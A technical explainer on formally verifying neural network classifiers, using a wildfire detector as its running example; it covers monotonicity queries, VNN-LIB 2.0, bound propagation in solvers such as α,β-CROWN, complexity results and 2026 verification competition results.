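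MetaRoom, one of the competition's benchmarks, uses pixel ranges to check whether image classifiers for indoor robots give an object the same label, out of 20, when the camera moves slightly. The original problem has one parameter, a distance along one axis or an angle around another, and a program computes each view from a dense cloud of points in space. Ladner and colleagues describe the competition's version as a simplification that records the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the camera's motion. This turns one parameter into 5,376 independent ranges. A linear layer could not replace the program that computes the views, because the point visible at a pixel can change abruptly as the camera moves.

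A counterexample in MetaRoom may therefore combine pixels from different camera positions into an image that no single position produces. The motions are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. This probably keeps most of the ranges narrow, but it also means that a proof covers very little movement.

### Other changes that fit a linear layer

By 2018, Kouvaros and Lomuscio were placing image transformations in front of a network as extra layers. They modelled a change of lighting as $\mu p + \nu$, where $p$ is a pixel's original value. This needs a linear layer with two inputs, μ and ν. For each pixel, the weight on μ is $p$ and the weight on ν is 1. A linear layer can produce any image that is the sum of one fixed image and other fixed images, each of the others multiplied by a parameter.

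The background may vary as well. If $t$ is fixed, $b + s \cdot t$ is still linear in $b$ and $s$, but the layer then takes 1,251 inputs instead of one. Even anchored monotonicity needs two copies of the classifier in this case, because its baseline varies too. If $s$ and $t$ both vary, the formula multiplies two unknowns, which a linear layer cannot do.

Some kinds of blur also fit. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which is a convolution. Let the kernel $k_0$ leave the image unchanged, let $k_1$ average over a neighbourhood, and let the amount of blur $z$, from 0 to 1, mix the two:

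$$k(z) = (1 - z)\,k_0 + z\,k_1.$$

Because convolution (written ∗) is itself a weighted sum, blurring an image $x$ gives

$$k(z) * x = k_0 * x + z\,(k_1 * x - k_0 * x).$$

For a given image, $k_0 * x$ and the difference in brackets are constant, so this has the same form as planting, and a linear layer encodes it exactly. For example, if the row (0, 9, 0) has black pixels on both sides and $k_1$ averages each pixel with its two neighbours, the blurred row is $(3z,\ 9 - 6z,\ 3z)$, which runs from the original at $z = 0$ to (3, 3, 3) at $z = 1$.

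A Gaussian blur, whose weights follow a bell curve, cannot be represented by a linear layer when its width varies. The weights depend on the width through an exponential function, and a mixture of a narrow bell curve and a wide one is not a bell curve. The wildfire sensor's blur function is also nonlinear, so the project trained a surrogate network to imitate it. If only the fire's intensity $I$ varied, with position and blur width fixed, no surrogate would be needed, because the patch would be a fixed picture multiplied by $I$, which a linear layer can produce exactly.

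### Comparing two strengths

A query for pairwise monotonicity needs two strengths, $s_1 \le s_2$, and two copies of the composed network. The property is violated if the second copy's score is lower than the first's.

The copies share their weights but receive different inputs, so the solver must track every neuron twice. In the wildfire classifier, the convolutions and the hidden layer after them produce 39,552 numbers for one image and 79,104 for two. How much longer a solver would take with two copies is unknown. Boetius and Leue leave experiments with their two-copy method to future work, and Refaeli and colleagues ran only anchored queries.

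Size is only part of the difficulty. Suppose the toy's second background pixel is 0, so the score is $s - 0.5$ and never falls as $s$ increases. A verifier that computes limits for each copy separately finds that both scores lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and from these limits alone, their difference could be anything from −1 to 1. Cutting the range into smaller pieces narrows the limits but never completes the proof, because the difference is exactly zero wherever $s_1 = s_2$, which leaves no room for error. The verifier has to use the fact that both scores come from the same function.

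A substitute that takes less computation is to run several anchored queries with different baselines, such as 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.9. Each needs only one copy of the network. In the toy example with weight 1, the query with baseline 1.1 reveals the fault, because a fire of strength 1.1 scores 0.6 and a fire of strength 2 scores 0.5. But even if all ten properties hold, the score could still rise and fall between neighbouring baselines.

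With one background and one pattern, pairwise monotonicity also means the slope of the score with respect to $s$ is never negative, so a query about the slope would need only one strength. VNN-LIB cannot express such a query yet, but Roy and colleagues mention a proposal to add network derivatives to the language.

### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express the two-copy query directly. Roy and colleagues explain that this version assumed a single network with one input and one output. Variables beginning with X stood for parts of the input, and those beginning with Y stood for parts of the output. A second copy's score had no variable name, so the query could not refer to it.

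The usual workaround was to move part of the property into the network. To compare two copies of a network, an engineer merged them into one ONNX file that could output the difference between their scores. LinearizeNN, a competition benchmark on a controller for taxiing aircraft, requires the controller's output to stay within a margin of a linear function of the inputs. Because this property compares outputs with inputs, the benchmark's proposers added a skip connection, which carries the inputs past the network and places them beside its output, and then a linear layer to compute the linear function. In ml4acopf, a benchmark on electric power systems, the proposers put sines and cosines into the network because VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions.

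Roy and colleagues see two drawbacks in merging networks. The solver cannot share limits between the copies, and the file it checks is no longer the one that will be deployed. The second drawback also applies to the planting layer, and so to every wildfire query. A proof about the composed network applies to the deployed classifier only if the engineer has joined the parts correctly, which is another reason for the sample tests.

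Version 2.0, released this year, allows a query to declare several networks and to mark one as a copy of another. The pairwise query for the toy then becomes:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input S1 real [1])
  (declare-output Y1 real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input S2 real [1])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))
(assert (and (>= S1[0] 1.0) (<= S1[0] 2.0)))
(assert (and (>= S2[0] 1.0) (<= S2[0] 2.0)))
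(assert (<= S1[0] S2[0]))
(assert (< Y2[0] Y1[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line requires both declarations to use the same model file, so different files that compute the same function do not qualify. The line allows a solver to reuse results about one copy for the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically, but they give no measurements.

A related keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure and different weights. An engineer could use it to ask whether a retrained classifier misses any planted fire that the old one detected. Version 2.0 also supports networks with several inputs or outputs and lets queries refer to values inside a network.

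Every declaration now also states a number type. The type `real` in the examples lets the solver treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the deployed network rounds its results. Anyone who uses `real` in a query accepts that rounding could make the answer wrong. Version 1.0 had no way to state which arithmetic the solver should assume.

In principle, version 2.0 can also express anchored monotonicity without a planting layer. For the toy example, the query would use the original two-pixel network, limit $x_1$ to between 1.5 and 2.5, and add the equation $x_2 = 2x_1$. The planting layer remains more practical because the wildfire classifier would need a similar equation for almost every pixel that the fire touches, and a solver that starts from separate pixel ranges could again lose the relation between the pixels.

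Ladner and colleagues report that all benchmarks in the competition's regular track came in both versions of the language. Four in the extended track came only in version 2.0, including one on monotonicity in the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. The tools could read most of the new files and used the old ones when a new file contained something they didn't support. A tool that supports version 2.0 may still not support two copies of a network, because the standard lets it declare support for single-network queries only. An engineer with such a tool still has to merge the copies by hand.

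## How solvers decide a query and why some take so long

After reading the network and query files, a solver starts with the steps that take the least computation. It first searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds none, it computes limits on the score that hold for the whole region of inputs, then tightens them. If the limits are still too loose to decide the query, the solver splits the region into smaller cases and repeats these steps on each. It stops when it finds a violation, proves every case or runs out of time.

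Albarghouthi calls a method approximate if it bounds a whole set of inputs at once, and complete if it solves a system of constraints describing the network. An approximate method can fail to prove a true property. The strongest current tools run a complete search that uses approximate bounds to settle the easy cases and splitting to handle the rest.

### Searching for a violation

Many solvers begin with projected gradient descent. The solver picks a starting input in the region, finds the direction in which the score falls fastest, and takes a small step that way. If the step leaves the region, the solver moves the input back to the edge. It repeats this many times.

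In the toy classifier with weight 1.2 on the negative term, the score rises until the strength $s$ reaches 1.5 and falls after that. A search that starts at $s = 1.7$ moves to $s = 2$, where the score is 0.3. This is below the baseline score of 0.5, so the solver can stop and return SAT. A search that starts at $s = 1.3$ moves to $s = 1$, where the score is 0.5, and finds no score below the baseline. It therefore helps to restart the search from several points.

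A simple gradient search found many of the violations in the 2026 competition. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool that runs a gradient search, computes bounds once and never splits. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 violations in the regular track, against 1,182 for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. But on SoundnessBench, whose designers planted violations that gradient search has trouble finding, α,β-CROWN found 45 violations and SuperSimple found none.

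### Bounding the score over the whole region

A proof needs a statement about every input in the region. Interval bound propagation provides the simplest one. It works through the network layer by layer and gives each neuron a lowest and a highest possible value. With weight 1, the toy's score is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2s - 3).$$

For $s$ from 1 to 2, the positive term lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the subtracted term lies between 0 and 1. The score is therefore at least 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A score below the baseline of 0.5 would satisfy the query, and this bound does not rule one out.

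As with the box of pixel values, the limit is so low because it combines a strength of 1 with a strength of 2. Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by keeping each limit as a formula in $s$ instead of a number. The positive term equals $s - 0.5$ exactly, since its ReLU always has a positive input. The other ReLU bends at $s = 1.5$, so the solver replaces it with a straight line that is never below it. The line through its end points, 0 at $s = 1$ and 1 at $s = 2$, gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(2s - 3) \le s - 1$. It follows that

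$$f \ge (s - 0.5) - (s - 1) = 0.5.$$

The $s$ cancels, the lower limit equals the baseline, and the solver returns UNSAT without splitting anything.

The same idea works for any ReLU. Let $z$ be the number that enters it, and suppose the solver already knows that $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU passes $z$ on unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, it returns zero. Neurons like these are called stable. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, and the solver uses two lines:

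$$\alpha z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ \le\ \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In a deep network, the solver works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron lowers the score, and with its lower line if the neuron raises it. When only the inputs are left, the result is a single linear formula whose lowest value over a box of inputs is easy to find.

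Each replacement loses some precision. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at $z = 0$, where the gap is $-lu/(u - l)$. This gap is 0.5 in the toy example and grows with the range of $z$. A wider region of inputs makes more neurons unstable and widens their ranges, and the looser limits on one layer then widen the ranges in the next. This is the main reason doubling the range of strengths in a query can turn a quick proof into a timeout.

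### What α and β do

The toy classifier is unusually easy to bound, because the line touches the ReLU at the two strengths where the score is lowest. The invented network from the comparison of proof and testing behaves less well. Its score is

$$y = 3 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2.5),$$

and over strengths from 1 to 4 its lowest value is 1, at $s = 2.5$. With a threshold of 0.5, persistent detection is therefore true, and a solver should be able to prove it.

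The negative term needs an upper line, and the line through its end points is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2) \le 2(s - 1)/3$. The positive term needs a lower line, for which the solver can choose any slope α from 0 to 1. The lower limit on the score is −5 with α = 0, −9 with α = 1, and −1 with the best choice, α = 1/3. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to this choice of slope. Ladner and colleagues describe the tool as adjusting the limits of the hidden layers and of the output together by gradient ascent, which improves them a little at each step.

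Even the best limit, −1, is below the threshold of 0.5, so the solver has to split. Suppose it splits on the sign of $s - 2.5$. If $s - 2.5$ is zero or negative, the positive term vanishes. The input to the other ReLU then only ranges from −1 to 0.5, its upper line drops to $(s - 1)/3$, and the score is at least 1. If $s - 2.5$ is zero or positive, both ReLUs pass their inputs on, and the score is exactly $4s - 9$, which is also at least 1. The score exceeds 0.5 in both cases, which completes the proof.

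The β deals with a complication in this last step. Over the original range of strengths, $4s - 9$ can be as low as −5, at $s = 1$, although $s = 1$ does not belong to the case. The solver needs a way to use the condition $s - 2.5 \ge 0$ without redrawing the region. It can subtract a multiple of the condition. For any β ≥ 0, every strength in the case satisfies

$$4s - 9 \ \ge\ 4s - 9 - \beta(s - 2.5),$$

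and with β = 4 the right-hand side is 1 for every $s$. With a single input, shortening the range to run from 2.5 to 4 would do just as well. But in a network with 1,250 inputs, the sign of a neuron is a condition on a mixture of many pixels, and no box of pixel ranges can express it. The multiplier can, and it costs little more than an ordinary bounding pass.

α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that every real input satisfies but some impossible combinations of neuron values do not. Another refinement dates from last year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, include a description of it by the tool's developers, who call it Clip-and-Verify. It discards parts of a region that the limits have already shown to be safe. In the toy with weight 1.2, for example, the linear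 limit is $0.7 - 0.2s$. If the query asks for a score below 0.35, only strengths above 1.75 can provide one, so the solver can drop the rest of the range and bound what remains more tightly. The developers report that this cut both problem size and running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

### Splitting the inputs or the neurons

Splitting cannot make up for poor limits. Suppose a solver checks anchored monotonicity on the toy with weight 1, using only intervals and halving the range of strengths whenever the answer is open. Each halving settles the left half, because its lower limit is exactly 0.5. The right half stays open:

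| Undecided strengths | Lower limit on the score | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.75 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.875 to 2 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

As with the boxes of pixel values, the shortfall equals the width of the last piece and never reaches zero, because the property holds with equality at $s = 2$. With a tolerance of 0.01, the same solver finishes after seven halvings.

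Every anchored query has such a point, because the baseline fire's score is the baseline itself. Linear limits can be exact there, but rounding may still put the computed limit at 0.4999999 and leave a small part of the range undecided. A small tolerance avoids a timeout caused by rounding rather than by the classifier's behavior.

When a solver splits on neurons, the number of cases is finite. A network with $k$ unstable neurons has at most $2^k$ combinations of signs, and the network is linear within each one, so exact methods can settle each case. Thirty unstable neurons allow about a billion combinations, although a solver with good limits can usually settle whole groups of them at once. When a solver splits on inputs, the number of cases depends on how many inputs vary. Halving the range of one strength gives two cases, whereas halving each of 1,250 pixel ranges once gives $2^{1250}$.

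PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits on the inputs for small networks and problems and on the neurons for larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits on both at once. When only the strength of a planted fire varies, splitting on the input is the natural choice, however many neurons the classifier has.

Two results from Ladner and colleagues show how much the limits and the unstable neurons matter. Agate, an early-stage tool, combines intervals with input splitting. On three queries about the five-input ACAS Xu networks, it took between 38 and 97 seconds, and α,β-CROWN took less than two seconds on each. The other result comes from the Relusplitter benchmark, whose proposers rewrote networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. A stable neuron whose input $z$ runs from 1 to 3 can, for instance, become

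$$2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z),$$

which always equals $z$ but contains two unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 queries in this benchmark, which also includes the original networks, while SuperSimple settled 52. Difficulty therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself.

### Encoding a ReLU with a yes-or-no variable

Some solvers hand the whole query, or a hard part of it, to a mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the unstable ReLUs need special treatment. For a ReLU with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $y$, the standard encoding adds a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

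$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le z - l(1 - a), \quad y \le u\,a.$$

If $a = 1$, these constraints force $y = z$ and allow only $z \ge 0$. If $a = 0$, they force $y = 0$ and allow only $z \le 0$. The variable $a$ thus records which side of the bend the neuron is on.

The toy example needs one such variable, for $z = 2s - 3$ with $l = -1$ and $u = 1$. The program minimizes $(s - 0.5) - y$. The minimum is 0.5 for either value of $a$, which proves the property.

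A mixed-integer solver usually begins by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy. In the toy example, the last two constraints become $y \le z + 1 - a$ and $y \le a$. Adding them gives $2y \le z + 1$, or $y \le s - 1$, which is the same line as before. The method therefore starts from the same approximation as linear bound propagation and splits in much the same way. Tight values of $l$ and $u$ are just as important. If they were −10 and 10 instead of −1 and 1, the line would allow $y$ to be 5.5 at $s = 2$, and the starting approximation would be useless.

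α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks, with limits that it has first tightened by adjusting α. It relies on Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and needs a licence for it on certain benchmarks. Anyone planning a verification should check this early, since several of the other tools also use Gurobi.

### Why no method is always fast

In 2017, Katz and colleagues, who developed an early solver called Reluplex, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. As with Wurm's result on monotonicity, this means that a method that always decided the question quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large class of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

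One of those problems is to decide whether a logical formula can be true, and networks can express such formulas. If 0 stands for false and 1 for true, the expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

is 1 if at least one of the three variables is true and 0 if all are false. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network can also compute $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is zero only at the two ends of the range. A competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, contains 100 networks built from random formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100. NP-completeness says that some queries must defeat any known method, and it leaves open whether the queries an engineer cares about are among them.

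The number of varying inputs is a better guide to how long a query will take. Suppose a solver has to cut each axis of the region into 100 pieces before its limits are tight enough. A query with one parameter, such as the strength of a planted fire, then needs 100 cases. The blur query, with two coordinates for position, a blur width and an intensity, needs $100^4$, or 100 million. At a millisecond per case, the first query takes a tenth of a second and the second takes about 28 hours. Real solvers cut only the parts that remain undecided, so they often need far fewer cases, but the number still grows with each added parameter.

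Theory supports this picture. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) connected verification with the question of whether a network can produce every possible output. Later work by some of the same researchers measures how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse a brute-force method that lists every region of inputs on which the network is linear and solves one small optimisation problem in each. For a network with $d$ inputs, at most $n$ neurons per layer and $\ell$ layers, of which $\ell - 1$ are hidden, the running time grows roughly as

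$$n^{(\ell - 1)d}.$$

In the worst case, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each has 10,000 regions for one input and $10^{16}$ for four, though a trained network may have far fewer.

Froese and colleagues also show that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, which is a widely used but unproven assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time. For a fixed number of layers, the number of inputs has to remain in the exponent of the running time. Even approximating a network's highest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

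A single input makes the problem easy only if the network is not too deep. Froese and colleagues find that it is still NP-hard to decide whether a one-input network ever produces a positive output when the number of layers has no limit. Folding explains how depth creates complexity. The function

$$g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Each further application doubles the number of rises and falls, so 20 layers with two neurons each produce more than a million straight pieces.

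### Listing the pieces along a line

Trained networks rarely fold their inputs this efficiently, so for a query with one parameter it is often practical to find every straight piece and examine the whole function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for this called ExactLine. It takes a network and two inputs $Q$ and $R$ and divides the line between them into pieces on which the network is exactly linear.

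For a ReLU layer, the calculation is short. Let $Q_i$ and $R_i$ be the numbers that enter neuron $i$ at the two ends of the line. The neuron switches on or off at the fraction

$$\frac{-Q_i}{R_i - Q_i}$$

of the way along, if this lies between 0 and 1. In the toy, the number entering the negative term's ReLU goes from −1 to 1, so the fraction is 1/2, which corresponds to $s = 1.5$. The other ReLU's input goes from 0.5 to 1.5. Its fraction is −1/2, which lies outside the line, so it adds no break.

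The layer's output is again a straight line between neighbouring breaks, and the method repeats the calculation for the next layer on each piece. Weighted sums and convolutions add no breaks, but max-pooling adds one wherever a different value becomes the largest in its block.

The result for the toy with weight 1 is three points, $s = 1$, 1.5 and 2, with the scores 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Because the score is straight between them, these three numbers settle all the requirements for this background and fire pattern:

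- Pairwise monotonicity holds if the scores never fall from one point to the next, or in other words if no piece has a negative slope. Here it fails between 1.5 and 2.
- Anchored monotonicity holds if no score is below the first one. Here it holds.
- Persistent detection holds if no score is below τ. Here it holds for any threshold up to 0.5.

Along a line, checking pairwise monotonicity no longer requires a second copy of the network. It takes the same computation as checking the anchored version, and the slopes also show where the score falls and by how much.

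Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the number of pieces grows at most polynomially with layer width, which agrees with the later formula for $d = 1$. In their experiments, the method often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On three networks that classify small colour photographs, a line from a black image to a test image had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. The wildfire classifier is smaller than the networks with more than 60,000 units and, once any final sigmoid is removed, uses only layers that the method supports. A planted fire also changes few pixels. On this evidence, the method should suit the wildfire queries about fire strength well.

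It also catches faults that sampling misses. Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the distance of an approaching aircraft in an ACAS Xu network and found a stretch where the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong one and back, which a plot from sampled distances did not show.

The method has limits that matter for a proof. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the positions of the breaks and the scores, so a slope very close to zero may come out with the wrong sign. The method also covers only one line at a time. An engineer could draw thousands of lines through the four-parameter blur region, but the fires between them would remain unchecked. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using the method in such regions to look for violations before starting a slower verifier.

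### Where solvers stood in 2026

The 2026 competition gave every tool cloud hardware of equal cost, most often a machine with a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A tool could score at most 100 points per benchmark, or 2,400 in the regular track and 600 in the extended one. These are the five leading tools of the thirteen in the regular track, as Ladner and colleagues rank them:

| Tool | Regular track | Extended track | Regular queries solved, of 3,373 |
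|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 600.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 574.0 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 478.0 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | did not enter | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 271.3 | 1,991 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools. Vibecheck is new. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and combined most of the techniques described above. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools all propagate linear bounds on a graphics card within a branch-and-bound search.

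Splitting accounts for much of the gap between these tools and a simple one. SuperSimple proved 544 properties, and α,β-CROWN, the winner, proved 1,982. The difference is partly because SuperSimple entered 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN entered 24. On a malware benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, but on CIFAR-100, a set of image classifiers, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The CIFAR-100 proposers had removed the queries that a basic bounding pass could prove, so the remaining queries required more than that. An engineer with a new query can therefore reasonably try a quick bounding pass first.

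A network's size alone doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which vary only a single pixel. The traffic-sign networks have fewer than two million parameters, but no tool proved any of their 45 properties, although α,β-CROWN found 36 violations. These networks replace the ReLU with a function that jumps between −1 and 1. Straight lines approximate a jump poorly, and because the function is flat on both sides of the jump, it gives a gradient search little guidance.

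The best evidence on timeouts comes from a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. Certified training teaches a network to resist small changes in a way that is also easier to prove. The benchmark's proposer took six image classifiers trained in this way and used α,β-CROWN to check local robustness on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, or 5%. The rate varied widely between networks:

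| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Timeouts in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 401 |

Among the CIFAR-10 networks, queries timed out less often on those that had to withstand the larger change, but these networks are also much less accurate. This is probably because training for a larger change forces a network into simpler behaviour, which is easier to bound but makes the network classify fewer images correctly. Widening the network for the smaller change raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points and more than doubled its timeouts.

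The timed-out queries alone used about 35 days of computing time. For the competition, the proposer chose 60 queries across the whole range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

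## Verifying several networks joined together

The wildfire project verifies detection under blur by placing its surrogate network for the sensor's blur in front of the classifier and verifying the two as one network. Engineers use the same construction for systems where several networks run in sequence or where a network's output steers a vehicle. Some steps in these systems do not fit into a single network, so engineers need other methods to combine what they know about each part.

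### The blur query step by step

The blur query has four inputs, $p = (u, v, \sigma, I)$, where $(u, v)$ is the fire's position within the central pixel, $\sigma$ is the blur width and $I$ is the intensity.

The composed network in the 2026 *veriFIRE* paper has three parts:

1. A surrogate network $B$ stands in for the manufacturer's blur function ψ. It takes the four parameters and outputs the 25 values of the patch, already multiplied by the intensity. Its layers have 64, 128, 64 and 25 neurons, with 18,521 parameters in total. To train it, the developers sampled many parameter vectors, computed the exact patch for each with the manufacturer's function, and taught the network to reproduce the results.
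2. A fixed layer $E$ inserts the patch into the background. It works like the planting layer, except that it has 25 inputs, each connected to one pixel in the centre of the current frame.
3. The classifier $f$ scores the resulting image.

The whole network computes

$$g(p) = f(E(B(p))),$$

and the query describes a $p$ within the permitted ranges for which $g(p)$ is below τ. Each background again needs its own query.

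The surrogate adds little to the size of the problem, since it has 256 hidden neurons and the classifier's convolutions and hidden layer produce 39,552 values. Most of the project's blur queries therefore probably timed out because of the extra parameters and how the solver's bounds change where the networks meet.

### Why limits loosen at a join

Suppose one network outputs the same number $r$ twice, with $r$ between −1 and 1, and the next network subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0. A solver that passes on only the range of each output must allow for one copy being 1 while the other is −1, so it bounds the result between −2 and 2.

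The blur patch contains relations of this kind between all 25 of its pixels. When the blur widens, the central pixel loses energy and its neighbours gain it. In a simplified version with two pixels, the centre receives $1 - w$ and the neighbour $w$, where $w$ runs from 0 to 0.4. If a classifier adds the two, every fire scores 1. A solver given only each pixel's separate range would combine the lowest centre, 0.6, with the lowest neighbour, 0, and get a lower limit of 0.6. It therefore could not prove the true property that every fire passes a threshold of 0.8.

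Linear bound propagation handles this example exactly, because it works back through the join to the original parameter and finds $(1 - w) + w = 1$. It loses precision when the first network is nonlinear. Suppose two separate neurons in the first network both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(r)$, and the next network subtracts one from the other. The solver replaces the first neuron with its upper line, $(r + 1)/2$, and the second with the best lower line, $r/2$. These lines differ by 0.5, so the solver bounds the result between −0.5 and 0.5, although the true answer is 0. Intervals alone would give −1 and 1. Splitting the range at $r = 0$ makes both neurons linear on each side and the bounds exact.

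In the blur query, such gaps can arise in each of the surrogate's three hidden layers and then grow in the classifier. Verifying the networks separately would avoid the long chain of layers, but the second query would then have to cover a box of 25 independent pixel ranges, and such boxes produce false counterexamples.

### Covering the surrogate's error

A proof about $g$ covers only the patches that the surrogate produces. Refaeli and colleagues checked the surrogate on data it had not seen in training, found errors below the sensor's noise floor, and concluded that the difference is negligible. This is reasonable as a physical argument, since the real sensor disturbs every image by more than the surrogate does. But the query doesn't allow for noise or for the surrogate's error. If the lowest score in the region is only just above τ, an error smaller than the noise could mean that the real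 score falls below τ and the fire is missed. A low average error on test samples, or even a low maximum, also doesn't bound the error between those samples.

After a SAT result, the engineer can rerun the counterexample with the manufacturer's exact function in place of the surrogate. The engineer can't check an UNSAT result this way because the solver returns no counterexample, and the exact function could still produce a low score for some parameters.

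To cover the error in a proof, the engineer needs a number η that limits it everywhere in the region:

$$|B_j(p) - I \cdot \psi_j(u, v, \sigma)| \le \eta \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every pixel } j.$$

The exact patch is then always $B(p) + e$ for some vector $e$ of 25 errors, each between −η and η. The new requirement is

$$f\big(E(B(p) + e)\big) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in the region and every } e \in [-\eta, \eta]^{25}.$$

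If a solver proves this, the original property holds for the manufacturer's function. The query has 29 inputs instead of 4. If the solver does not accept branches, the network can carry each error alongside the surrogate's hidden layers as $\mathrm{ReLU}(e_j + \eta) - \eta$, which always equals $e_j$ and uses only stable neurons.

The query may be easier than its 29 variables suggest. When η is small, the solver can split only the four physical parameters and subtract a fixed amount for the errors, equal to η times the sum of the absolute values of the 25 error weights in its linear bound. If that amount exceeds the distance between the lowest score and τ, however, splitting the four parameters will not complete the proof. The errors also vary independently in this query, whereas the surrogate's real errors follow a pattern, so a SAT result may combine errors that never occur together.

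One way to find η, which a test set alone cannot establish, is to evaluate both functions on a regular grid and bound how much the error can change between grid points. For example, if each parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the grid spacing is 0.01, every point is within 0.005 of a grid point in each parameter. If the largest error on the grid is 0.01 and the error changes by at most twice the largest change in any parameter, then η = 0.01 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.02. With four parameters, the grid has $101^4$ points, or about 104 million. A verifier can compute an upper bound on how steep the surrogate is, but only the manufacturer can guarantee one for ψ. Refaeli and colleagues list verifying the blur network as future work.

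A cruder method keeps four inputs and raises the threshold instead. If a change of one unit in any pixel changes the score by at most 0.5, errors of 0.02 in 25 pixels can change it by up to 25 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.25. It would then be enough to prove that the surrogate's fires score at least τ + 0.25. But if scores range from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.9, the required score is 1.15, which no classifier can reach, and this justifies using the 29-input query.

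### Steps that do not fit into one network

The blur query assumes that the two frames are already cropped and aligned. Cropping at a fixed location is a linear operation, because each output pixel is a copy of one input pixel. In the wildfire system, however, the crop location depends on the candidate network's output, so a tiny change in the image can move the crop and change every pixel the classifier receives. Standard network layers cannot conveniently express such an abrupt change.

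The competition benchmark NN4Sys includes networks used inside computer systems, such as learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. A learned index is a tree of networks in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's proposers found this switch inconvenient or impossible for verifiers to handle, so they trained one larger network to do the whole job. This made the benchmark usable, but verifying the larger network does not verify the original tree, because the larger network is a different program with its own errors.

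With only a few branches, an engineer could keep the original networks and write one query for each branch. The query for branch 3, for example, would describe an input for which the first network selects that branch and the network on it gives a wrong answer. If all the queries return UNSAT, the cascade is correct. This becomes impractical for crops, because a 25 by 25 crop has 300,608 possible positions in an image of 640 by 512 pixels, and each would need its own query.

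Aligning the frames is easy once the camera's movement is known, because each aligned pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, which a linear layer can compute. The calculation stays linear if the movement varies slightly in one direction. When a fixed image shifts by a fraction $a$ of a pixel, each pixel becomes $(1 - a)p_0 + a\,p_1$, which is linear in $a$. If the image shifts in two directions, the formula multiplies two unknowns and is no longer linear. Estimating the movement is hard because it normally involves searching for the best match between the frames, and the result of that search can also jump.

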